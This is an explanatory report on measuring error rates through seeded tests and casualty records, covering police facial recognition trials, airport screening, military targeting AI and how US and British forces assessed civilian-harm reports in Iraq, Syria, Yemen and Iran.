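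The researchers also seeded the reviews with 30 patients who had recovered, and hid the outcomes. The median answer for these patients was the highest on the scale, a better than even chance, and no answer was below the 25 to 50 percent category. When specialists saw 34 cases again at least a year later, their answers typically did not change.

These are good results, but the seeded cases could only test whether the specialists were too pessimistic. Seeding some of the registry's 340 patients with known poor outcomes would also have tested for undue optimism. The specialists saw the recovered patients' records up to discharge, which probably made these patients easier to judge than someone who died within days. In all the real cases, the specialists knew that the patient had died, which may have lowered their estimates. Specialists from the hospital that had treated the patients gave lower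 estimates than outsiders did.

*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* uses these ratings to compare prediction models. Some models learned only from 1,068 patients with known outcomes, while others also learned to match the specialists' average estimate for 1,429 patients whose outcomes are unknowable. The Brier score in the table is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and predicting 50 percent for everyone would score 0.25.

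| Model | AUC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Average distance from specialists, unknown outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41 points |
| Moderately matched to specialists | 0.883 | 0.230 | 12 points |
| Strongly matched to specialists | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5 points |

All three models rank the known patients equally well, but their predictions for the others differ widely. The known patients are unusual because 68 percent of them recovered, whereas the specialists' median estimate of the chance of recovery for the rest was below 1 percent. Nobody can establish which model is right about the patients who died. The strongly matched model's predictions are closest to the specialists' estimates, but it gives a low probability of recovery to nearly everyone, including patients who recovered. A system can therefore do well in a test on known cases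 and still fail on the cases it was built for.

### Volunteers in a crowd

Police forces in Britain use live facial recognition, which compares faces passing a street camera with photos on a watchlist and alerts officers to a match. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's national measurement institute, ran a large seeded test of this technology. Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, describes the design:

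1. The team recruited and photographed 401 people aged 12 to 76, from agencies for actors and extras and from the police cadets.
2. Most volunteers walked past the cameras about ten times during five real police deployments in London and Cardiff in summer 2022. A barcode on each volunteer's badge logged the walks, of which there were about 4,000.
3. The police left the volunteers off the live watchlist, so that no officer would stop them. NPL replayed the saved video later against a test watchlist of about 178,000 custody photos.
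4. In one replay, the test watchlist also included the volunteers' photos. If the system failed to recognize a volunteer, that was a miss.
5. In another replay, it did not include them. Any alert for a volunteer was then false.

About 132,000 other people walked toward the cameras. NPL discarded their alerts because nobody knew who they were.

The 2023 report tested software from NEC. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) gives the latest results, from applying another vendor's software to the same footage. The two vendors use different scales for the threshold, the similarity score at which the software reports a match.

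| Software and threshold | Volunteers recognized | False alerts in about 4,000 walks |
|---|---|---|
| NEC, 0.60 | 85% | 10 |
| NEC, 0.62 | 82% | 2 |
| NEC, 0.64 | 79% | 0 |
| Corsight, 50 | 92% | 21 |
| Corsight, 55 | 89% | 7 |
| Corsight, 60 | 87% | 2 |
| Corsight, 63 | 83% | 0 |

NEC's software also reached 89 percent at a threshold of 0.60 when NPL relaxed the settings for detecting faces, but this produced two more false alerts.

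The test list is much longer than real watchlists, which makes rare errors frequent enough to count. NPL assumes that false alerts fall in proportion to the length of the list, so seven false alerts with a list of 180,000 photos would correspond to one per 5,700 passers-by with a list of 18,000.

The 4,000 walks overstate the sample size, because a face that causes an error once tends to cause it again. All seven of Corsight's false alerts came from three people. NPL's standard error allows for this repetition, and it implies that the rate could plausibly be as high as one in 2,400. The absence of false alerts at the strictest thresholds is evidence about only 401 faces.

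The small number of errors also limits comparisons between groups. At a threshold of 55, NPL found no statistically significant racial difference in Corsight's false alerts, but only three people triggered them, too few to reveal a difference. At 45, where 27 people triggered false alerts, the rate was 3.5 percent for Black volunteers and 0.1 percent for white ones. NEC's software showed a similar pattern at its lowest threshold, where 22 of the 33 people with false alerts were Black. Raising the threshold makes false alerts rare for everyone, but the test can't show whether those that remain are spread equally across groups.

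A seeded test measures the miss rate and the false positive rate, but precision, the share of alerts that are right, also depends on how many wanted people walk past. On the busiest test day, about 38,000 people passed the cameras. At one false alert per 5,700 people, there would be about seven false alerts. If 20 people on the watchlist also passed, Corsight's software would recognize about 18 of them, and its precision would be 73 percent. Precision would fall to about 21 percent if only two passed.

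### Why volunteers are easier to recognize than fugitives

NPL took the volunteers' watchlist photos on the day of the test, whereas a wanted person's photo may be years old. NPL also asked volunteers not to look down at their phones as they approached the camera, and excluded deliberate evasion. The miss rate for wanted people is therefore probably higher than the measured one.

Street conditions also changed the results. NEC's software recognized 85 percent of volunteers when more than 70 people a minute were approaching and 91 percent when the crowd was thinner. On the most crowded day, it recognized 91 percent of volunteers taller than 170 centimeters but only 77 percent of shorter ones, probably because other people blocked the camera's view. An evaluator can adjust for conditions that the test recorded. For example, 85 percent is a better starting point than the average of 89 percent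 for a station where the crowd is always dense.

In Cardiff, extreme heat broke the cameras, and the police set up a replacement without the normal adjustments. The software then missed more volunteers. NPL changed the detection settings and replayed the video, which restored the earlier accuracy. Using the replay was reasonable for comparing groups of people, but the police could not rerun the operation that afternoon. A test of the whole operation would also have to count the original result, from before NPL changed the settings.

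Test results apply only to the product tested. According to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex police pause*, campaigners noticed that Essex Police had used NPL's test of NEC's software to justify a threshold of "0.6 or above", although the force used Corsight's software.

Photo quality matters as well. NPL tested NEC's software on searches for still photos in a police database, and the software ranked the correct person first every time. But the testers had taken these photos themselves and usually retook bad ones. The Home Office's *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55* covers an NPL test of a different product, which trained operators in all police forces use to search the Police National Database. DIGIT reports that the false positive rate in that test was 5.5 percent for Black people, 4.0 percent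 for Asian people and 0.04 percent for white people, though NPL said this occurred in a limited set of circumstances.

### What police logs leave out

The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) logs the force's use of live facial recognition in London. It lists true and false alerts, arrests and the estimated number of faces, but has no column for wanted people whom the system missed. In Ilford on January 6, the system scanned about 18,000 faces and produced 12 alerts, all of which the police confirmed.

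A seeded test can help fill that gap. The police set the threshold at 0.64, at which NEC's software recognized 79 percent of volunteers. If that rate still applies, 12 true alerts imply about 15 wanted people, of whom the system missed three. It probably missed more, for the reasons above.

The force has reported a false alert rate of 0.0003 percent across more than three million faces, according to BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. Eight of the ten false alerts involved Black people, which the police attributed to a very small sample. The low false alert rate doesn't show the system's precision or miss rate.

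A system's misses matter most when it finds nobody. Liang (2026) reports in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that London's rail police spent £320,000 scanning more than 500,000 faces, which led to one false match and no arrests. Either hardly anyone on the watchlist passed the cameras, or the system missed them. If there were no true alerts and the system recognizes 80 percent of wanted people, the rule of three implies that probably no more than about four passed. If it recognizes only 20 percent, as many as 15 could have passed. Sending volunteers past the same cameras would show what share of people the system recognizes.

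### Planted threats at airports

Airports plant test cases in their screening in two ways. Software can insert a stored picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag, then record whether the screener stops the bag. This is easy to repeat often and tests the screener's attention. A covert tester can also carry a dummy weapon through the checkpoint, which tests the scanner, the screener and the physical search together.

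Inserted pictures test the screeners but not the scanner, so the results can understate how many real weapons get through. Suppose screeners stop 90 percent of the inserted pictures and the same share of real weapons that show up clearly, but the scanner produces a clear image of only 70 percent of real weapons, and screeners never spot the rest. The checkpoint then misses 37 percent of real weapons, while the miss rate on inserted pictures is only 10 percent.

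Covert tests are expensive, so there are usually few of them. If officers catch 14 of 20 testers, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 46 to 88 percent. Testers also have to choose what to carry and where to hide it, and an attacker may choose differently. Inserting pictures frequently can make screeners more alert than they would be if weapons almost never appeared. Inserting them less often can reduce this effect, but it then takes longer to collect a useful sample.

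### Seeded tests of targeting systems

Few results from tests of targeting systems are public. In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force told Defense One about an experimental system that was right about 25 percent of the time in real conditions while reporting 90 percent confidence, according to Air Force Times. He blamed the training data.

If the system's confidence had been accurate, about 90 of every 100 outputs with 90 percent confidence would have been right. A small seeded test can expose an error this large. If the system gets only five of 20 known targets right, a true rate of 90 percent is practically impossible. The account lacks the number of cases and an exact definition of "right", so it can't be used to estimate precision.

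Air Force Times also cites Pentagon data published in 2024, in which Maven correctly identified about 60 percent of objects and human analysts 84 percent. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's figure fell below 30 percent. These results are too old to describe the system used in the 2026 war against Iran, but the effect of weather shows why any such figure has to be reported with its test conditions.

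Shoker and Dorsey cite a more recent Pentagon result, in which an AI assistant reportedly cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97 percent during an Army exercise. They object that faster work isn't necessarily more accurate. The organizers could have tested accuracy too by removing some known schools and clinics from the records and counting how many the analysts still found.

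They also argue for testing the model together with its data, its operators and the pace of real operations. Suppose a system nominates 1,000 targets in an exercise and 100 are wrong by design, so its precision is 90 percent. Analysts with 20 minutes per file might reject 80 of the wrong ones, leaving 20. With 20 seconds per file, they might reject only 10, leaving 90. Such tests should use recorded data or a training network, because a planted target on a live list could lead to a real strike.

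Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* proposes a narrower test, in which a system fails if it recommends a strike where a protected emblem, such as the red cross or red crescent, is present. According to the article, the Pentagon has no specific requirement that targeting algorithms recognize aid workers. The article proposes that the Pentagon's test office add one, and that commanders be required to certify that a system has passed tests suited to local conditions.

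A useful version would need many scenes, because even if a system recommends no strikes in 300 scenes with emblems, the true rate at which it recommends strikes in such scenes could still be as high as 1 percent. The test should also include lawful targets without emblems, since a system that never recommends a strike would otherwise pass.

Many protected people and places carry no such emblem. Just Security reports that a 2021 US strike in Kabul killed an aid worker and nine other civilians after the military mistook water jugs he had loaded into his car for explosives. Testers could add footage of civilians loading containers, as well as the logos of aid organizations, which differ from the emblems protected by the Geneva Conventions. This method can only test for mistakes that testers have thought of.

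A test of recognition also doesn't show whether the records are current. The school in Minab was part of a Revolutionary Guard compound until it was walled off sometime between 2013 and 2016. Sources briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that the US military had drawn its coordinates for the strike from outdated intelligence. A system could identify every building in a test correctly and still recommend striking the school if it relied on the old record. To test for this, an evaluator could choose sites whose use changed on a known date, supply the old record with recent images, and count how often the system or its reviewers flag the conflict.

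## Reading military records of civilian casualty investigations

Tests on known cases can't show how often a military hits the wrong people in a real war. The main official evidence is the military's own files on civilian casualties. The largest public set comes from the air war that a US-led Coalition fought against Islamic State (ISIS) in Iraq and Syria from 2014. *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (Khan, 2021) analyzes 1,311 files that The New York Times obtained through freedom of information requests and lawsuits, out of at least 2,866 that the military had written. The files cover strikes up to January 2018, but the US military still judges casualty reports by the same standard of proof.

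### How the Coalition handled a report

Piper, Dyke and Varghese (2022), in *Coalition's 'request for information' system in the spotlight*, describe the review stages. They work with Airwars, a British group that monitors civilian harm. Together with Khan's account, their description gives four steps:

1. **Intake.** The military notices a possible incident itself or, more often, receives an allegation from a nongovernmental organization, a news outlet or social media.
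2. **Initial assessment.** An officer goes through a list of yes/no questions, such as whether the report gives a specific location and whether the logs show a Coalition strike there. A single "no" closes the case as non-credible.
3. **Civilian Casualty Assessment Report.** If every answer is "yes", assessors write a somewhat longer report, which can draw on video, chat logs and the intelligence behind the strike. Many cases end here as non-credible.
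4. **Formal investigation.** The most detailed review is the AR 15-6, named after an Army regulation. Assessors recommended a full investigation in fewer than 12 percent of the cases they found credible.

A report is credible if it is "more likely than not" (a probability above 50 percent) that the strike caused civilian casualties. The number of credible reports is therefore not an estimate of the number of true ones. If 100 reports each have a 40 percent chance of being true, none of them is credible under this standard, although about 40 are true.

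For most reports, no one got as far as weighing probabilities. To pass the initial assessment, a report needs enough detail to match it with a strike, which people who have just lost their home in a bombing may not be able to supply.

### Where true reports drop out

The military found 216 of the 1,311 reports credible. Assuming it labelled the other 1,095 non-credible, it rejected about a quarter of them because they lacked details such as a specific location or a 48-hour time frame. It rejected more than half because it found no matching strike in its logs, or found too many possible matches.

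Nobody had established whether civilians died in either group of reports, so an evaluator should record them as unresolved rather than false. If they are treated that way and all the military's other decisions were right, Coalition strikes harmed civilians in at least 16 percent of the 1,311 reports, and possibly in 79 percent or slightly more. The true share is probably well below the upper limit, because another air force may have carried out a strike that is missing from the logs. But Khan found many logs that were incomplete or inaccurate, and the Coalition often knew about these problems.

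Assessors could also search in the wrong place. In January 2017, an officer read that a strike had hit a funeral in West Mosul, checked the logs for strikes near the closest cemetery, and closed the case. The strike, which killed 11 people, had hit mourners at a family home, as a video attached to the first reports suggested.

When a case reached video review, the footage was often too short to show rescuers carrying out the dead. A strike on the Zerai neighborhood of Mosul in January 2017 killed 16 civilians. The military rejected the report of civilian deaths after watching 82 seconds of video, and reversed its decision in September 2020, after years of inquiries from the Times.

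Witnesses could have filled such gaps, but investigators visited the site in only one of the 1,311 cases and interviewed witnesses or survivors in two. Captain Bill Urban, a spokesman for US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs US operations in the Middle East, replied that investigators may be unable to visit sites in hostile territory. This is a fair explanation for many cases during the fighting, but it doesn't justify concluding from a lack of evidence that nobody died.

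The unit that carried out a strike often assessed it too. One special operations unit rejected a report of up to nine deaths near Raqqa in a single paragraph, writing that it had reviewed its strikes and found no evidence of casualties.

The Coalition also seems to have been less likely to accept reports from outsiders. Outsiders supplied most allegations, but the Coalition's own pilots and analysts reported about 67 percent of the incidents it had admitted by 2018, according to Airwars' *Credibility Gap*. Outside reports may have been less accurate on average, but they were also the most likely to lack the coordinates and times that the checklist required.

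### What happened when the Coalition asked for details

The Coalition sometimes wrote to Airwars for missing information. Piper and colleagues selected 91 such requests from December 2016 to October 2017 and matched 70 of them to the files the Times had published. The categories in the table overlap.

| What happened | Cases out of 70 |
|---|---|
| Airwars supplied exactly the information requested | 37 |
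| The Coalition closed the case before Airwars replied | 18 |
| The Coalition closed the case because the casualties were not broken down by location | 15 |
| The Coalition took the case beyond the initial assessment | 7 |
| The Coalition accepted that it had harmed civilians | 3 |

The Coalition accepted 4 percent of these cases, compared with 16 percent of all the files. This doesn't prove that it wrongly rejected the other 67. The Coalition had asked for help because the reports were vague, so they were probably harder to confirm than most. Airwars was also judging how the Coalition had treated Airwars's own evidence.

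The 18 early closures are stronger evidence because closing a case before the requested information arrives is a mistake whether or not the allegation is true. Piper and colleagues found no sign that the Coalition reopened any of these cases. In one case, the Coalition asked for the coordinates of a strike in Tabaqa, Syria, that had reportedly killed three women. Airwars narrowed the location to an area of 350 by 260 meters, but the Coalition had already rejected the report as too vague. A year later, it still cited insufficient information.

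The process sometimes worked. After Airwars sent locations for another set of strikes in Tabaqa, the Coalition searched its logs again and accepted that it had killed one civilian and injured another. Local sources had reported 10 to 20 deaths. Airwars estimates that if the Coalition had handled the other 36 cases with exact information the same way, it might have acknowledged at least 50 more deaths.

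### Two death counts

The Coalition had acknowledged 1,417 civilian deaths by the time of this comparison, while Airwars counted at least 8,168. According to Airwars (2023), the figures had risen to 1,437 and 8,198 by June 2023, and 37 cases were still open.

The deaths that the Coalition acknowledged are about 17 percent of Airwars' count. This figure doesn't measure the share of all deaths that the Coalition acknowledged, because both counts have gaps. Airwars relies heavily on local reports, but more than half of the incidents that the Coalition confirmed in Iraq had no public local report, so some deaths are known only from the military's files.

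The Coalition's total is too low partly because the Coalition rejected true reports and partly because it undercounted deaths in the cases it accepted. Khan found that where journalists or nongovernmental organizations had already investigated on the ground, the official death toll roughly matched theirs. In other credible cases that the Times visited, the death toll was nearly double the official one.

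In 2017 the coalition's commander, Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, defended its record by challenging anyone to find a more precise air campaign in history. Urban told the Times that the military did its best in the circumstances, that its numbers might change, and that disagreement with outside groups did not make its efforts less sincere. Neither argument addresses the gap, because a bomb can hit its intended building and kill a family inside, and a sincere assessor can reject a true report for lack of coordinates.

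### Britain's stricter test

The standard of proof can affect the count of civilian deaths more than the quality of the investigation does. Britain was the second most active member of the Coalition, and its Ministry of Defence applied a stricter test in practice than "more likely than not". It acknowledged a death only if it had positive evidence, usually imagery, that a British strike had caused it. By 2018 it had acknowledged one civilian death in more than 1,700 strikes, and none in the battles for Mosul and Raqqa, where British forces hit almost 1,000 targets.

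The United States had acknowledged about one death for every 40 of its strikes and other actions. At that rate, British strikes would have killed more than 40 civilians. Airwars calls Britain's claim of zero civilian deaths in Mosul and Raqqa a statistical impossibility. It is safer to call the claim implausible, because Britain may have had tighter rules on when to strike. Greg Bagwell, a former deputy commander of the Royal Air Force, also did not find it credible to claim no casualties "just because you have got no evidence to the contrary".

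Airwars referred 40 incidents in East Mosul to the ministry:

- In 28, the ministry said there had been no British strike nearby on that date.
- In six, it could not tell whether British forces were involved.
- Five were cases that the Coalition had classed as non-credible.
- One was still open.

The first group is useful evidence in Britain's favor, and Airwars praises the ministry for publishing enough detail to rule out such cases. But the official total counts the six indeterminate cases and the open one as zero deaths. An evaluator should report these seven cases separately.

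Relying on imagery also hides deaths inside buildings, because a camera overhead can't see the people there. In Raqqa, 63 percent of British strikes targeted buildings. Yet of the incidents the Coalition accepted in Mosul and Raqqa, only 2.5 percent were explicitly due to civilians being inside a targeted building, while more than a third happened in the open.

### Wrong targets and bystanders

The military applies the label "credible" both to civilian deaths that follow from a wrong flag and to those that follow from a correct one, as in the earlier example of a militant bombed at home with ten civilians.

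| Strike | Intended target | What happened | Type of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near Raqqa, November 2016 | An ISIS explosives factory | A later review found it was more likely a cotton gin | Wrong target |
| Mosul, June 2016 | An ISIS fighter on a motorcycle | The strike also killed five civilians nearby | Bystanders |
| Hawija, June 2015 | An ISIS car-bomb factory | The explosives inside blew up and killed as many as 70 people | Bystanders |
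| Mosul, April 2016 | An ISIS recruiter in a house | The recruiter survived, and four civilians died | Missed target |
| Tokhar, July 2016 | Three ISIS "staging areas" | The military and villagers disagree about who was there | Disputed |

Tokhar shows how the label can depend on who investigates. The military concluded that 7 to 24 civilians had been "intermixed" with ISIS fighters, which makes them bystanders. The Times found that more than 120 civilians had died, and survivors told the paper that there had been no sign of ISIS near the houses, where villagers were sheltering from the fighting. If the survivors are right, the military identified the wrong target.

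Such disagreements may explain part of the large difference in how often misidentification was reported. In the military's records, it played a part in 4 percent of credible cases, or about nine of 216. At the sites where Times reporters found witnesses, it was a major factor in 17 percent. If that is a percentage of the 35 credible cases where they located the exact impact area, it equals six cases, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 7 to 34 percent. The reporters didn't choose the sites at random, so their figure shouldn't replace the official 4 percent as an estimate for the whole war.

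Both percentages leave out some of the errors that matter most for a targeting system. If the military kills a civilian man and records him as a fighter, and nobody outside the military reports his death, no casualty file exists. Lawrence Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser, and a colleague warned in a 2018 military study that US reports were likely to systematically undercount misidentifications when few troops were on the ground.

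### The Kabul strike

On August 29, 2021, a US drone struck a car in Kabul. American officials said the car had been full of explosives. A New York Times investigation found that the strike had killed ten members of one family, including the driver, an aid worker whose water jugs the military had mistaken for explosives. The military then acknowledged its mistake.

The military's formal investigation, which the Pentagon later partly declassified, shows how officers interpreted the evidence to fit the label. They treated the driver's careful loading of the car as suspicious. Trees and a courtyard overhang hid civilians from the camera. After the strike, officers took a large second explosion as confirmation that the car had carried a bomb, but investigators later judged a propane or gas tank the more likely cause.

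An evaluator relying on the first official statement would have recorded the strike as a correct flag with strong physical confirmation. That label changed because reporters could reach the house, interview relatives and retrace the driver's day, and it might have stood if the strike had been in a remote village.

A similar dispute followed a strike in Syria in May 2023. The US military announced that it had targeted a senior al-Qaeda leader, while local rescuers reported that the dead man was a 60-year-old farmer. More than a month later, a US official said the military was no longer confident that it had killed an al-Qaeda leader. An evaluator should therefore record each label with its date and the evidence behind it, instead of overwriting the old label.

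### What an evaluator can extract

| Item | How to use it | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of the error | Sort cases into wrong target, undetected civilians, late arrivals, missed target and secondary explosion | The forms had no boxes for specific causes, and the fields for causes and lessons were mostly empty or redacted |
| Reason for rejection | Separate reports that assessors disproved from those they could not match or locate | The stated reason may rest on a faulty log |
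| Time to closure | Measure from the strike and from the report to each decision | Open cases have no end date, and closed ones may reopen |
| Evidence consulted | Record the length of the video, witness interviews and site visits | Attachments are often missing |

The causes of mistakes are worth collecting even when the records can't provide an error rate. Several reviews found that analysts had mistaken an ordinary object or movement for a threat. In Ramadi in 2015, analysts saw a man dragging an "unknown heavy object" into a building, and a review on a larger screen found that the object was a child. Testers can turn each of these mistakes into a seeded case for an AI system.

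Calculating the average time to closure from closed cases alone makes the process look faster than it is. By August 2026, the US military had accepted three incidents from its spring 2025 campaign in Yemen and was still reviewing 15 others. If those 18 are all the cases, the median time to closure is more than 15 months, because most are still open.

The files can't provide an error rate, because both intake and acceptance are selective. Ignoring false acceptances, the number of acknowledged incidents is

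strikes × P(harm) × P(report | harm) × P(acceptance | report and harm)

Suppose an army carries out 1,000 strikes and 100 of them harm civilians. If people report 60 of these and the army accepts 30 percent of the reports, it acknowledges 18 incidents, an apparent rate of 1.8 percent instead of 10. If it then hires better investigators and accepts 60 percent, it acknowledges 36 incidents, and its apparent rate doubles although its strikes are no more dangerous. Firing the investigators would lower the apparent rate again.

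The rate would also describe strikes that harmed civilians, not AI flags that were wrong. To evaluate an AI system, someone would have to link each file to the target the system nominated, then separate cases where the target was wrong from cases where bystanders were harmed.

### The Pentagon builds a program and takes it apart

In August 2022, after critical press reports on strikes in Syria and Kabul, the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce and investigate civilian harm. The plan's 11 objectives and 133 actions included creating a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, standard procedures and a shared database of incidents. By the end of 2024, the military had hired more than 160 people for this work, according to Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector’s Report*.

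The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found that by February 2025 the military had mostly completed seven of the eleven objectives and partly completed the other four. The database, due to open that October, would have standardized how commands recorded incidents, addressing some of the gaps that make the older files hard to analyze.

In February 2025, officials under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed eliminating the center or cutting it sharply. Hegseth announced no decision, but the Army stopped funding the database, the program's steering committee stopped meeting, and many of the staff left or moved to other work. Rose and Allam (2026) reported in *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* that Hegseth had polled top commanders about cutting the program, and all of them wanted to keep it intact. In August 2026,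 they reported that the Pentagon was considering a partial restoration.

The center's staff fell from 40 in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, and two officials confirmed in July 2026 that it was still nine (Turse, 2026, *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*). The officials also said that the remaining staff may not investigate major incidents such as the strike on the school in Minab. Just Security puts the center's staff at seven and the whole program at about a tenth of its former size. CENTCOM's team fell from about ten people to one.

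Turse reports that the center has developed an AI assistant to speed up assessments. It could help one person search logs and match locations. It would also need its own seeded test, because a tool trained on the Coalition's past decisions might reject vague but true reports faster.

The legal duties remain. US law still requires the Pentagon to:

- have a policy on civilian casualties and oversee compliance with it
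- offer the public a way to submit allegations
- run the center
- give Congress and the public yearly data on civilian harm.

The inspector general concluded in May 2026 that the Pentagon may not be complying with its own policy, and that it lacked many of the staff and tools needed to comply. The under secretary responsible rejected the recommendation to write a compliance plan. He argued that the Pentagon met the law because it had designated a senior official and the center still had full-time staff. The inspector general replied that the law also assigns them specific tasks.

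The military produced its annual report on 2025 under the reduced system. Associated Press' *U.S. airstrikes killed over 150 civilians in Yemen* (2026) reports that the military acknowledged 153 deaths and 243 injuries from three strikes in Yemen, based on intelligence, imagery and open sources. The Yemen Data Project, an independent monitor, counted at least 238 deaths in the campaign, according to The Intercept's *Total Whitewash* (2026). The official figure is 64 percent of that count, a much higher share than for the Coalition. But two strikes account for 148 of the 153 deaths, so the higher share is weak evidence that the military has become better at recognizing smaller incidents.

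The report counted no civilian deaths from US strikes on boats in the Caribbean and Pacific, which killed more than 120 people in 2025. The administration calls the dead "narcoterrorists" but has published no evidence for this.

The 2026 war against Iran will not appear until a later annual report. In May, CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, told senators that there was one active civilian casualty investigation, into the Minab strike, after US forces had used 13,629 munitions. Asked about public reports of nearly 40 strikes on hospitals and schools, he said his command had not looked into them. Five days later, he testified that his team had spent the weekend reviewing the reports and found that only Minab matched a US strike. A weekend may be long enough to compare the reports with strike logs, but the Coalition had dismissed some true cases at that step.

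## Building an independent count of civilian harm

A military that checks casualty reports only against its own strike logs will miss deaths that the logs leave out. An evaluator can build an independent count by visiting airstrike sites to find the rate of harm per strike, collecting public reports of deaths to compile a record of incidents, or comparing several lists of the dead to get a total for the war.

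### Visiting every strike site

In a ground sample, investigators choose an area and visit every strike site in it, including those nobody complained about. Khan and Gopal (2017), in *The Uncounted*, describe how they did this in northern Iraq after local forces drove ISIS out. Azmat Khan is the reporter who later analyzed the Pentagon's casualty files.

1. The two journalists chose three areas of different sizes: downtown Shura, a small town that many people had left during the fighting; downtown Qaiyara, a larger municipality; and Aden, a crowded neighborhood in eastern Mosul.
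2. They went street by street, with satellite images from before and after, to find every airstrike from the period of ISIS control. They left out damage from ground combat and houses that residents had demolished in revenge. This gave them 103 sites.
3. At each site they interviewed witnesses and searched the rubble for bomb fragments and signs of ISIS, such as weapons. They also mapped the houses and facilities that ISIS had used nearby, and checked every reported death with local administrators, security forces or health officials.
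4. They gave the coordinates and date ranges to US Air Force analysts in Qatar, who compared them with the Coalition's strike log.

The last step was necessary because the Iraqi Air Force had bombed the same areas. The analysts called a site a "probable" Coalition strike if the log listed one within 50 meters. This limit was too strict because the log contained errors. The nearest logged strike to Qaiyara's water plant was 600 meters away, yet the Coalition had published a video of a direct hit on the plant. Khan and Gopal therefore also used a limit of 600 meters.

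| Sites | Strikes | Strikes that killed civilians | Share | Civilians killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 50 meters of a logged strike | 30 | 6 | 20% | at least 21 |
| Within 600 meters of a logged strike | 65 | 15 | 23% | at least 54 |
| All | 103 | about 21 | 20% | 75 |

The wider limit may include some Iraqi strikes. Who carried out each strike hardly affects the share that were deadly, which is about one in five in every row, but it greatly affects the number of deaths for which the Coalition was responsible.

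According to the Coalition's data at the time, 89 of its more than 14,000 airstrikes in Iraq had killed civilians, or about one in 157. The rate the journalists found on the ground was 31 times as high. Khan told Airwars that the Coalition had acknowledged none of the 75 deaths. More than a month before publication, the journalists had sent the Coalition names, photos and witnesses' contact details for every case within 360 meters of a logged strike, but it answered only their other questions.

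### How far the one-in-five rate can be stretched

If the 103 strikes were a simple random sample, the standard error would be √(0.204 × 0.796 / 103), or 4.0 percentage points, and the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 13 to 28 percent. Even the lower end is about 20 times the official rate, so chance cannot explain the gap.

The true uncertainty is larger, because strikes in the same area tend to have similar results. In Qaiyara, 13 of 40 strikes killed civilians, or 33 percent. That leaves about eight of 63 in the other two areas, or 13 percent. The usual correction multiplies the variance by a design effect,

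1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

where *m* is the average number of strikes per area and *ρ* is the correlation between strikes in the same area. With 34 strikes per area and a correlation of only 0.05, the design effect is about 2.7 and the interval widens to between 8 and 33 percent. If the journalists had visited 103 strikes spread over 30 areas, it would have been 12 to 29 percent. An evaluator with a fixed budget should therefore visit many small areas, although this means more travel and more checkpoints.

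Khan and Gopal did not choose the areas at random, so no formula accounts for how that choice affects the rate. Several features of the sample probably make the rate too low for Iraq as a whole. The sample leaves out western Mosul, which may have had the most civilian deaths of the war, and all strikes after December 2016, when a rule change let more ground commanders call in strikes. Gopal told Airwars that the Coalition had better informants in this region than in Anbar province. The families of ISIS members had fled or were in camps, so the sample misses any of their children who died.

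The comparison could also be unfair to the Coalition. All three areas are built-up, while the 14,000 strikes include any on fighters in open country, where there are fewer civilians to hit. If half of all strikes were of that kind and never killed a civilian, the national rate would be about 10 percent, still 16 times the official rate.

The journalists also looked for the reason behind each deadly strike. In about a third of the strikes, there had been an ISIS target close by. In about half, they could find no such target. One strike near Qaiyara's rail yard killed five members of a family. It relied on an informant who had seen an ISIS mortar under some trees, but ISIS moved the mortar before the Coalition acted.

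### Recording harm from public reports

Investigators can rarely visit strike sites while the fighting continues. Open-source recorders can start on the first day, because they work from news reports, social media and official statements. Airwars' *Methodology note* (2023) explains how the group does this in Gaza:

1. Arabic-speaking researchers look for claims that an explosive weapon killed or injured civilians at a particular time and place. They gather all sources on the incident, whatever the sources' politics.
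2. A separate team locates the incident on a map as exactly as it can.
3. The researchers compare the claims with statements by Israel's military and Palestinian armed groups, to judge who was responsible.
4. They record a minimum and maximum number of civilians and fighters harmed, and match victims' names to the health ministry's lists where possible.
5. They grade the incident, and change the grade if new information appears.

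| Grade | When Airwars uses it |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | One side has accepted responsibility for the harm |
| Fair | At least two sources report the harm, and at least one names the attacker |
| Weak | Too few sources support the harm or the likely attacker |
| Contested | Sources blame different sides |
| Discounted | Later information suggests that the original reports were wrong |

Some of these rules can make the count of civilians too high. Airwars assumes that a victim was a civilian unless a source indicates otherwise, so it will count a fighter as a civilian if no report mentions his role. When sources disagree about the status of three dead men, it records 0 to 3 civilians and 0 to 3 fighters. The rule for naming an attacker is also loose, because local sources in Gaza seldom name Israel and take its responsibility for granted. Deaths from a misfired Palestinian rocket could be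 attributed to Israel if nobody disputes the first report. Two news outlets that repeat the same post also look like two sources, although they provide no more evidence than the post itself.

Other errors make the count too low. Airwars cannot record a death that nobody reports, and deaths are most likely to go unreported where few journalists work, phone networks are down or a whole family has died. In Qaiyara, Khan and Gopal met a mother whose two children had died under a collapsed staircase, and no public database contained their deaths. The downtown Qaiyara sample had 13 deadly strikes, and Khan recalled at least two certain matches between the sample and Airwars' records.

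In 2017 Airwars and the Coalition drew opposite conclusions from the weakness of local reporting in Iraq. Airwars' director, Chris Woods, thought his group might be missing many deaths, though its estimate of up to 3,000 was already six times the Coalition's. The Coalition's former commander, General Townsend, wrote that critics relied on scant information from questionable sources and that their figures were vastly inflated. The ground sample supports Woods, at least in the three areas it covered.

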